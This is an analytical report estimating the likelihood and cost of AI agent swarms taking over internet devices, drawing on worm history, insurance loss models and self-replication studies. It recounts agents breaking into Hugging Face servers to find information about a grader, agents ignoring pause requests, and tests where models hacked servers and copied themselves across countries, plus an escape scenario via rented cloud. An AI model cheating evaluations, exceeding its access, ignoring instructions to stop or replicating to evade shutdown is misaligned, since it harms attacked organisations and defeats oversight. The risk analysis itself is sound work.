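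In the most serious incident, Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account of it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. This makes it hard to believe that the attack was a stunt to show off powerful new models, as some commentators suspected of the incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the attack was not just one company's failure. The recorded incidents support this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but there is too little evidence to judge other developers' models. AISI's incident is especially useful evidence because a different organisation ran the test with its own setup, and an Anthropic model was responsible for nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

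His description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group is only partly accurate. Wijk and colleagues did find agents that risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. But these agents often had little of their budget left, and some thought the grader would disqualify them anyway. Recruiters among the agents also pressured them. The group was not very disciplined either, since agents got in each other's way and some ignored requests to pause.

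None of these incidents tests Amodei's most important claim, that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. The agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because they found nothing there about the grader. A stronger swarm with the same aim might break into many more companies while looking for an answer, or it might cheat successfully within an hour and stop. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how far such agents would go. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of future incidents to examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse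 in different circumstances. The terms agreed with OpenAI left that question out of the July investigation.

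## Estimating whether agents could spread and persist

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on 41 servers and lost their access within about two days. Agents would have to control 100 million devices for 30 days to satisfy the event question above. That requires reach (getting into enough machines), speed (getting into them before people react) and persistence (keeping control afterwards). Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, achieved each of these long before AI agents existed.

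### What earlier worms and botnets achieved

| | Slammer | Conficker | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | January 2003 | November 2008 | August 2016 |
| Machines infected | At least 75,000 | 5 to 13 million after a year | 600,000 at its brief peak |
| Early doubling time | 8.5 seconds | No comparable figure | About 75 minutes |
| How long it lasted | Spread almost complete in 10 minutes | Nearly a million machines still infected six years later | About 100,000 devices left after seven months |
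| What contained it | Network filters and patches | A coalition that cut the machines off from the author | Router patches and, probably, action by network operators |

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) warned that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines. A few months later, Slammer confirmed the warning about speed by reaching more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Many networks were filtering its traffic within an hour, but that was far too late to limit the spread. Slammer carried no destructive code, but it clogged networks badly enough to ground flights and disable cash machines. Owners could easily remove it by restarting the server and then patching it or closing the port, IT World Canada reported.

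Conficker had the reach that Slammer lacked, but its author got little use out of it. Infected computers checked a daily-changing list of web addresses for instructions, and a coalition of companies, researchers and domain registries took over the addresses first. The author then raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that the coalition had less than three weeks to arrange blocking across more than 100 countries and largely succeeded. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's domain names, describes a containment effort of nearly a year. The containment had lapses, and the author managed to update almost a million machines. A criminal group also used part of the botnet to sell fake antivirus software.

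Cleaning the machines was much less successful. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and that Conficker was disappearing even more slowly than people were replacing old Windows XP computers. Machines can therefore stay infected for years after a botnet's owner has lost control of them, but Amodei's "persistent botnet" requires that control to last.

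Mirai was nearly the reverse. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, explains that it infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, and that restarting a device removed it. Yet it stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for weeks, presumably because it kept finding new ones and recapturing those it had lost. The various people who ran it launched more than 15,000 attacks and temporarily crippled some large internet services, although the devices had very little computing power. The number of infected devices on one Colombian network later fell by 98.5 per cent, which suggests that the network's operator stepped in.

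None of the three worms combined great reach, high speed and lasting control. 100 million devices is also at least seven times Conficker's size after a year. But each worm relied on a few known weaknesses, so one patch or filter could stop much of its spread. Conficker's author took about four and a half months to release five versions. Agents that found new weaknesses as defenders closed the old ones might adapt in hours, which is the best reason to think the past record understates the danger.

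### What a swarm costs to run

An ordinary botnet runs on the machines it hijacks. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, so it needed almost none of its host's resources. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 100 million times as much as Slammer, and it runs quickly only on powerful hardware. Agents would avoid this problem if they directed the botnet from a data centre, but they would need someone to provide one.

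Suppose a swarm has 1,000 agents, each agent writes a million tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost $20. The swarm would cost $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day, and $14.4 million over the 30 days in the event question. That is a lot for a criminal gang but little for a government or a large AI company. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, according to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026).

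The swarm would cost less to run on open-weight models. If $20 is the price of a model like Claude Opus 4.6, and open-weight models are cheaper by the same ratios as on AISI's cyber ranges, the swarm would cost about $260,000 a day with GLM-5.2 and less than $7,000 a day with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The true cost could be far lower still. AISI's $85 run with Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens, or 85 cents per million. The rate is probably this low because agents read much more than they write and providers charge less for reading. If the million tokens an hour include reading, the swarm would cost about $20,000 a day with Opus 4.6 and under $300 with V4-Pro. AISI took these prices from the developers' advertised rates and notes that real costs may vary. V4-Pro, the cheapest model, is also much weaker. It did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old.

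### Whether dependence on computing is a restraint

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks agents are easier to stop because they need models and computing. He told Sabin that companies selling access to a model can watch for abuse and cut off access, and that attackers who switch to open models still have to pay for computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, since something outside the agents' control apparently stopped all the main coordinators at once.

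Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies. He thinks agents could escape their developers' control. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he describes an agent that arranges to run on an outside cloud service, where its developer cannot switch it off. The agent might pay for the service itself, or someone else might be paying without knowing it was there. It could then hack more hardware or find money, such as Bitcoin.

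Human criminals have done both for years. Crawley and Tanaka point to cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The ring that sold fake antivirus software through Conficker was a $72 million business, according to Asghari and colleagues, and that sum would pay to run the example swarm for 150 days at the full price. But we lack evidence that agents can steal computing or earn money reliably enough to support themselves, and there seems to be no public case of a swarm doing so. A server with expensive AI chips is also harder to hijack unnoticed than a home router, because its owner is probably paying for every hour of use.

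Aguirre's scenario is also harder to carry out if the agents use a closed model, because the model still runs on its developer's machines even if an agent moves its files and software to a rented outside server. To operate independently of the developer, the agent would have to steal the model's parameters or switch to a weaker open model. The restraint Lee describes is therefore strongest for the most capable agents, which are the ones Amodei has in mind.

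John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that a takeover was unlikely anytime soon because today's best models need massive data centres and few places could host them. He is right about the largest models. He also said the fear would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Researchers had published practical evidence of this four months earlier, though for smaller models.

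### What tests of self-replication have measured

In 2024, METR described the danger as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025, AISI's RepliBench split the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters out, setting the model up on new hardware, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on RepliBench. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, but cautioned that this did not mean models would succeed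 under real conditions.

RepliBench scored each skill separately, so a model could do well without being able to combine the skills. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claimed the first evidence of a model completing the whole task. It noted that earlier evaluations had found models weak in creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence. But Air and colleagues point out that demonstrations before their work gave the agent access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

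Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did test the break-in. They told agents to get into a vulnerable server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy.

| Open-weight model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% (9 of 47 runs) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% (0 of 25) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% (4 of 31) |
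| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% (16 of 48) |

The models failed mostly after the break-in. With the largest Qwen model, success fell most when one agent handed the copying over to a second, which often couldn't even find the model's files. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The largest model refused 77 of 124 times and, counting those refusals, produced a copy in only 7 per cent of runs. Leaving out refusals is reasonable when judging ability, since people can often train an open model not to refuse quite easily.

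Closed models improved quickly on the same test. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third. But these models were asked to copy a Qwen model, because they had no access to their own parameters.

In one trial, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India, without human help and exploiting a different weakness each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one trial is little evidence of how often one would succeed. In separate trials with the largest Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and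 6 per cent for the third.

Every server had one easily exploited weakness, no defences, and suitable AI chips. The vast majority of machines on the internet have no such chips. The agents were also following instructions, so the results measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) on inclination, who found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of machines.

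Developers have made self-replication less important in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but removed that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### When copies become a growing population

A few successful copies will die out if people shut them down faster than new ones appear. Crawley and Tanaka express this as

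τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of agents and τ is the time one attempt takes. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents is lost during τ. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ.

In the chain run by Air and colleagues, each copy took about 54 minutes. If a third of attempts succeed, each success adds one agent and nobody shuts any down, the population doubles roughly every two hours. To shrink it, defenders would have to remove more than a third of the agents every 54 minutes, which would be hard. But a third is the success rate on easy targets. If the rate on the live internet were 1 per cent, the average agent would have to survive for nearly four days to keep the population level. The forecast is very sensitive to the rate on the live internet, which nobody has measured.

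Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that if larger groups of cooperating agents are better at breaking in, so that q rises with N, there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows. Suppose each success adds one agent per existing member and 20 per cent of agents are lost per round. If 100 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and 1,000 agents succeed 30 per cent of the time, the critical size is between 100 and 1,000. A safety test with 50 agents would then look reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether a swarm of 5,000 would grow.

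Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a prediction. Two of its assumptions favour growth in large populations. It assumes that suitable machines never run short, which is doubtful for servers with AI chips. It also assumes that the fraction of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, whereas Conficker brought so many defenders together because it was so large. They mention both points as possible extensions.

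### What the defenders can do

A forecast of a lasting takeover in 6 to 12 months needs few assumptions about patching, because patching is reliably slow. The Slammer worm used a weakness that Microsoft had fixed half a year earlier. About 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch against Conficker more than two months after Microsoft released it, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's report. Schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to fix their software, Gulf News notes. Agents would therefore find many unpatched weaknesses, although fewer on the best-defended systems.

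It is much harder to assume that coordinated takedowns would fail. Defenders only have to cut the 100 million devices off from whoever gives the orders, as the coalition did with Conficker, rather than clean each one. Such efforts can fail. In 2008, the security company FireEye and its partners took the Srizbi spam botnet away from its owners for about two weeks, but the owners regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to continue. A swarm might also change its channels faster than a coalition of volunteers could respond. But a forecaster who expects the swarm to survive has to assume that it would keep doing so for weeks, against governments and large companies with strong reasons to spend money on stopping it.

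The forecaster must also assume that providers would not cut the agents off in time. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the swarm attacking Hugging Face was its own, so a slow response is plausible, but a takeover of the internet would be much harder to overlook. The assumption becomes more plausible later in Amodei's window, because open models may by then have caught up with the closed models of September 2026, and no developer can cut off an open model. Cloud companies could still shut down the rented machines that those models run on.

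AI-assisted defence is the hardest countermeasure to judge. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that people cannot react fast enough to a high-speed worm, so defences have to be automatic. AI could provide such defences, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already encourages organisations to use them. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the strongest models before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. That lag has been shrinking, and it would not help against a swarm that began inside a leading laboratory. Forecasters who expect a takeover must assume that attacking agents would beat defending agents of similar ability on most of the internet. In the published tests, agents mostly attacked undefended networks, so the results provide very little evidence for or against that assumption.

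## Estimating the losses

Amodei put the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars if agents did outlast the defenders and hold a large part of the internet for a month. He did not say whose losses he was counting or over what period, and those choices alone can change the figure for one event more than tenfold.

### What counts as a loss

In a hypothetical case, ransomware, a program that locks a company's files until the company pays, shuts a furniture factory for two weeks. The factory spends $2 million on investigators and new computers, which is its direct cost. It loses another $5 million, which insurers call business interruption, because it sells nothing while still paying wages and rent. The shops that sell its furniture and the merchant that supplies its timber lose $3 million between them. The economic loss is the total, $10 million. The insured loss is only the part that insurers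 pay, perhaps $1 million, because many of the firms have no cover and the others have policies with limits.

If customers wait and buy their tables a month later, the factory can make up some of the lost output with overtime, which reduces the economic loss. Adding up every firm's lost sales would overstate that loss, because the price of a table includes the cost of the timber, which the timber merchant also counts as a lost sale.

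Economists sometimes use a much broader measure, the output a country loses over several years. They compare its gross domestic product (GDP) after the event with a projection of what GDP would have been without it. This includes effects that no single firm would report, such as cancelled investment and lower consumer confidence.

*Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), a study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the risk-modelling firm Cyence, estimated the losses from a hypothetical wave of attacks through a flaw in a popular operating system. In the extreme case, the economic loss was $28.7 billion, of which $2.1 billion was insured. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the cost of the attacks.

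Amodei's word "damage" most naturally means economic loss. An event would have to be far larger to cause the same amount of insured loss, but a fairly modest one might cause that much lost output over five years.

### The costliest events so far

NotPetya is usually regarded as the costliest cyberattack on record. The destructive malware was aimed at Ukraine in June 2017 but spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware cost $8 billion worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017).

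In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models and insures against cloud outages, estimated that this caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of those losses.

In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers.

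| Event | Estimated cost | What the estimate counts | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | Damage worldwide | White House |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $8 billion | Cost worldwide | Insurance Journal |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the largest US companies | Parametrix |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Economic loss in the UK | Cyber Monitoring Centre |

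A loss of $300 billion would be about 30 times that from NotPetya, and $200 billion, the low end of Amodei's range, would be 20 times. Both are far beyond past experience, but the Jaguar Land Rover case makes them a little easier to imagine. Losses would total $300 billion if about 120 companies of that size all stopped work for five weeks.

Some older worms have much higher loss estimates. NANOG's *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a 2004 post on a mailing list for network engineers, lists estimates by the firm Mi2g of $37.1 billion for the Sobig worm and $22.6 billion for MyDoom. By those figures, NotPetya would not be the most costly worm, and $300 billion would be only about eight times the largest loss. But the post describes Mi2g as "not necessarily well respected". It also makes the good point that many people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so if companies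 had budgeted for this, a worm that forced one more rebuild may have added little to their costs.

### Why totals for cybercrime are unreliable

In 2011, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley criticised surveys of cybercrime losses. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling the results up to a population of 200 million adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true. Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

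Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and his co-authors argued in 2012 that a single total for cybercrime losses mixes very different things, so they separated what criminals earn, what victims lose and what everyone spends on defence. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Estimates for a botnet run by AI agents could also differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on which of these amounts they count.

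This criticism applies most strongly to annual totals for all cybercrime. Maynard repeats an estimate that attacks cost businesses as much as $450 billion in 2016. Amodei's figure looks comparable to an ordinary year's losses by that estimate, but the estimate covers a whole year of attacks of every size. Even if it is roughly right, it is weak evidence of how much damage one event can do.

The estimates for single events are more reliable. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate covers a known stoppage at one company and its suppliers, so it does not depend on scaling up a survey, although the smaller firms' losses are still modelled. Parametrix also avoided scaling up a survey by working from a fixed list of companies, but it sells insurance against such outages, and its figure leaves out everyone not on the list. Merck, FedEx and Maersk each reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars from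 NotPetya, but much of the $10 billion figure is an estimate of what other victims lost. Many organisations hit by WannaCry never published a loss, so most of the $8 billion figure for that attack must be extrapolation.

### How to price an event that has not happened

Modellers have no victims to ask about a future event, so they build up the loss from its parts:

L = N · [D · v · (1 − r) + c] + K

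N is the footprint, the number of organisations hit, and D is the average number of days each is out of action. Each organisation loses value v per day, later makes up a share r of that loss, and spends c on recovery. K is the knock-on losses of everyone else.

Suppose an attack shuts down 200,000 firms for five days and each firm loses $50,000 a day (all the numbers here are invented). The firms lose $50 billion but later make up half of it, which leaves $25 billion. Recovery at $100,000 per firm adds $20 billion, and knock-on losses of $15 billion bring the total to $60 billion. If the outage lasts ten days and nothing else changes, the total rises to $85 billion. If the attack instead hits twice as many firms for five days, the total rises to at least $105 billion.

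Companies' accounts and past insurance claims give reasonable values for v and c. The footprint and duration of an unprecedented attack are mostly guesswork, and the estimated loss depends heavily on both.

*Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a model in which these guesses are explicit. The insurer Beazley built it with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re. They broke an attack into four steps: getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and doing damage. For each step, they estimated what share of companies would be vulnerable and how often the attack would succeed, then multiplied the results. If the attack succeeded at half of the remaining companies at each step, for example, one in 16 of all the companies would suffer the full loss.

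For those companies, the interruption cost is daily revenue multiplied by the share of revenue lost, the profit margin and the number of days the outage lasts. The modellers used a range of outage lengths because a few companies always take much longer than average to recover. Companies that stop the attack partway still pay for investigation and repairs. The model also includes companies whose suppliers have been hit. It assumes that this group is one-fifth the size of the group hit directly, and that each company in it has half the interruption cost.

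One study applied three scenarios to 20,000 made-up insurance policies and scaled the results to a world market with $14 billion in annual premiums. In the first scenario, self-spreading malware caused insured losses of 247 per cent of premiums, or about $35 billion. In the second, corrupted software from a widely used supplier caused losses of 200 per cent, or $28 billion. In the third, an attack on industries that rely on computer-controlled machinery caused losses of 92 per cent, or about $13 billion.

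The modellers chose values close to the upper limit of what they thought technically possible, and they gave the scenarios no probabilities. When they increased the footprint by half, the losses also rose by half. Georgiou finds it somewhat reassuring that the results are similar in size to the extreme losses in commercial models. The similarity is weak confirmation, because there has been no real catastrophe to check any of the models against.

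These are insured losses, so the economic losses would be several times higher. In Maynard's two scenarios, insurance covered about 7 and 15 per cent of the extreme loss. At those rates, $35 billion in insured losses would imply an economic loss of roughly $230 billion to $480 billion, which is in Amodei's range. But the insured share has probably grown since 2017, when premiums were about $3 billion to $3.5 billion. If that share has doubled, the economic loss would be about $115 billion to $240 billion. This is a crude conversion between different scenarios, but it suggests that a loss of $200 billion or more is near the limit of what these specialists can imagine from malware.

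### Worms, cloud outages and payment systems

In 2004 two security researchers, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, estimated the damage that the worst plausible worm could do in the United States by attacking common Windows services. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, calls the calculation crude, and its purpose was to judge how seriously society should take the threat. The NANOG post gives their range as $52 billion to $103 billion. Even after two decades of inflation, the upper figure would be below $200 billion. The same worm would probably do more damage today because far more of the economy runs on computers, but defences are also better.

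Maynard's other scenario is an outage of cloud services, which rent out computing power to thousands of companies. Activists hide malicious code in software that cloud providers use to run many customers' systems on one machine. The code lies dormant for a year, then crashes the servers on a set date. Engineers need 24 hours to find it and another 24 to write a fix, then have to restart everything. Customers lose service for between 55 hours and nearly six days.

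| | Large loss | Extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 12 to 18 hours | 2.5 to 3 days |
| Average economic loss | $4.6 billion | $53 billion |
| 95% range | $1.6 billion to $10.9 billion | $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion |
| Insured loss | $0.6 billion | $8.1 billion |

The extreme outage lasts between four and five times as long as the large one but costs more than eleven times as much, so the loss per day in this model is higher in the longer outage. Companies can cope with losing their systems for an afternoon more easily than for a third day. The 0.3 per cent of businesses with revenues above $1 billion bore about 85 per cent of the extreme loss, so an attacker who reached only small firms would do far less harm.

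The $53 billion is roughly what Superstorm Sandy cost in 2012, according to Lloyd's *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017). The estimate covers only the United States, Canada, Britain and Europe, and it leaves out injuries, property damage, lawsuits and lost customers. For a narrower scenario, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, also from Lloyd's and based on research with the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimates a loss of $15 billion to the US economy.

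Lloyd's (2023) published a far larger estimate for an attack on a major financial payments system, which it modelled with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. The average loss was $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. This is output lost over five years, so it can't be compared directly with the $53 billion. It includes the secondary disruption that Lloyd's describes in *Counting the economic cost*, such as stalled supply chains and lower productivity and consumer confidence.

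The $3.5 trillion is also an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by how likely each is.

| Version | Loss over five years | Stated chance | Stated return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | Not stated; about $9 trillion by calculation | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

Lloyd's chances and return periods are inconsistent. It gives the major version a 3.32 per cent chance of happening within five years and a return period of 30 years. But an event expected once in 30 years has about that chance of happening in a single year, and a chance of nearly 16 per cent over five years. If 3.32 per cent is the five-year chance, the return period is about 150 years. Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion uses the same percentages, so it works out at either $28 billion or $140 billion a year,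 depending on whether they cover five years or one. Anyone who uses these probabilities should say which period they have assumed.

All these models except Weaver and Paxson's come from the industry that sells insurance against the losses, and Lloyd's has a reason to publicise frightening numbers. But an insurer that relied on exaggerated estimates would charge too much and lose business, while one that underestimated the risk could go bankrupt. Florêncio and Herley's criticism largely does not apply to these models, because they do not scale up survey answers, but the modellers' judgement of what an attacker could achieve is just as hard to verify.

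### Whether any model includes AI agents

The models that give dollar figures describe malware or attacks by people, and their scenarios don't include AI agents. In April 2026, insurers were still treating AI as something that makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*. The article reports the views of CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers and thought this approach might need to change.

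CyberCube's later *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026) goes further, treating agents as a possible new kind of attacker, acting either on purpose or by accident. It sorts AI losses into six families. The attack on Hugging Face falls under "automated decision failure", as does an airline chatbot's promise of a refund that did not exist. AI-enabled worms fall under a separate family, in which AI provides new ways to exploit people and machines. That family also includes JadePuffer, which encrypted a company's database in July 2026 and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Laux and colleagues call it the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by an AI agent.

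Their framework gives no loss estimates for any of the six families. It does show why the insured loss from a rogue swarm would be hard to predict, even for someone who knew the economic loss. Cyber policies distinguish between malicious and accidental acts, and a swarm that breaks into companies to pass a test does not fit easily into either category. Many policies also don't mention AI, so insurers and customers might only find out in court who pays.

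Agents could change several inputs to a loss model. Agents that search for a different weakness at each target could hit more companies than even Georgiou's extreme scenarios allow. They could also make outages longer. In Maynard's cloud scenario, the malicious code does nothing new after the servers crash, so engineers have to repair the damage only once. A swarm that still had access could cause another failure as soon as the engineers finished. William Altman of CyberCube told Artemis that AI also shortens the time between a break-in and the disruption, so a company's ability to recover may come to matter more than its ability to keep attackers out.

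However, AI can also speed up recovery, as it sped up Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. Agents that control a machine also may not interrupt its owner's work. In the formula, a swarm that searched only for information, like the one in July, could have a very large N and a v close to zero.

### Working backwards from $300 billion

One way to assess Amodei's total is to work out how much disruption it would take to reach it. The world economy will produce $123.6 trillion in 2026, or about $339 billion a day, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses October 2025 projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

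| Economic loss | Complete halt to world output | A tenth of output lost | A tenth lost, half later made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 14 hours | 6 days | 12 days |
| $300 billion | 21 hours | 9 days | 18 days |
| $900 billion | 2.7 days | 27 days | 53 days |

The United States produces about $87 billion a day, so a loss of $300 billion there alone would require a third of the country's output to stop for ten days.

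Losing a tenth of output is a larger disruption than it may sound, because much output does not stop when computers do. Crops keep growing, and tenants keep living in their homes, which GDP also counts as output. If only half of the economy can be interrupted, that half would have to lose a fifth of its production for nine days. If half of the lost production were made up later, the disruption would have to last 18 days to cause the same loss.

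Counting recovery costs somewhat reduces the disruption needed to reach $300 billion in losses. If 10 million firms each spent $10,000 on checking and restoring their systems, that would come to $100 billion, even if no one lost a day's work. To cause the remaining $200 billion, a tenth of world output would have to stop for about six days, or twelve if firms later recovered half of the lost output. Recovery can account for a large part of the losses. In Georgiou's model, companies that stopped the attack partway accounted for between 26 and 73 per cent of the insured losses.

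Another way to reach the total is to count companies. As a rough check, the model's builders assumed that corrupted software would cost a company with revenues above $1 billion about $20 million on average. At that rate, a loss of $300 billion would take 15,000 such companies, more than the 12,000 they estimated have cyber insurance. In practice smaller firms would bear some of the losses, but the attack would still have to reach a large share of the world's big companies at about the same time.

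**Cloud services** could cause losses on this scale if they were down for long enough. Maynard's extreme outage lasts two and a half to three days and costs $53 billion. At that rate, an outage would have to last 14 to 17 days to cost $300 billion. At the top of his range, $121 billion, it would take about a week. A shorter outage might be enough, because losses grow faster than the length of the outage and companies depend on the cloud more than they did in 2017. But it might also have to last longer, because companies would find ways around a long outage and providers would put all their resources into ending it.

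The failure of one widely used software supplier is unlikely to cause $300 billion in losses unless it lasts much longer than the CrowdStrike outage. That figure is about 55 times Parametrix's estimate of the losses from that outage. The estimate omits most of the world's companies, so the true multiple is smaller, but still large. Most of the companies affected by the outage were working again within days. In Madduluri's scenario, agents compromise several suppliers. Losses would therefore reach $300 billion only if the attack disrupted many companies and they recovered slowly.

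Payments and electricity are different because nearly every other business needs them. Even the mildest version of the 2023 payments scenario costs $2.2 trillion over five years, seven times the total in Amodei's example, so a much smaller failure could reach hundreds of billions on that measure. For electricity, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in 2015 in which malware damaged 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They put the cost at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. The cost is so high because engineers would have to repair or replace the damaged generators, rather than just restore software from a backup.

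A botnet of household devices would cause far less than $300 billion in losses on its own. Replacing all 100 million devices in the event question at $100 each would cost $10 billion. The replacement bill would reach $300 billion only if each device cost $3,000, far more than a home router. The owners would also lose some time and convenience, but losses would be large only if the agents used the devices to attack something more important, or also controlled machines that companies, banks or power stations depend on.

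Even a loss of $300 billion might be hard to see in economic statistics, because it is about a quarter of one per cent of a year's world output, and forecasts of global growth often change by that much for other reasons. Anyone settling a question about the damage would have to rely on estimates built up from individual companies and industries, as with NotPetya. The question should therefore specify the kind of loss, the period it covers and the organisation whose estimate will count.

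## Combining probability and loss

Even if Amodei's dates and loss figure are both right, they aren't enough to determine how large the risk is, because a capable swarm must also get loose, make the attempt and outlast the defenders. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, then multiply all the probabilities and the loss together.

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each one assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

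| Step, by 12 September 2027 | All halved | Middle case | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swarm is capable of a takeover | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| It gets loose and is inclined to attack | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **All three happen** | 0.125% | 1% | 8% |
| **Expected loss, if a takeover costs $300 billion** | $0.375 billion | $3 billion | $24 billion |

The expected loss is the average loss over many imagined repetitions of the same period. Two careful people could easily differ by a factor of two on every row, yet the highest expected loss here is 64 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the damage widens the range further. If the damage is $200 billion in the low case and $900 billion in the high case, the expected loss ranges from $0.25 billion to $72 billion.

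The capability date also affects the probability in the second row. A swarm that becomes capable in January 2027 has eight months to get loose before the deadline, while one that becomes capable in August has only a few weeks. A forecaster who expects the capability later in the window should therefore usually lower the 20 per cent, even if the 50 per cent stays the same.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar chain by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which a capability exists, someone misuses it, and harm follows. Wisakanto and colleagues sort probabilities into broad bands instead of giving exact values, which is sensible when small disagreements can change the answer so much.

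### Where such chains go wrong

The steps in a chain often depend on each other. A swarm able to take over the internet would be much harder to stop than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days. If a forecaster used that attack to estimate the 10 per cent chance that defenders fail, the estimate may be too low.

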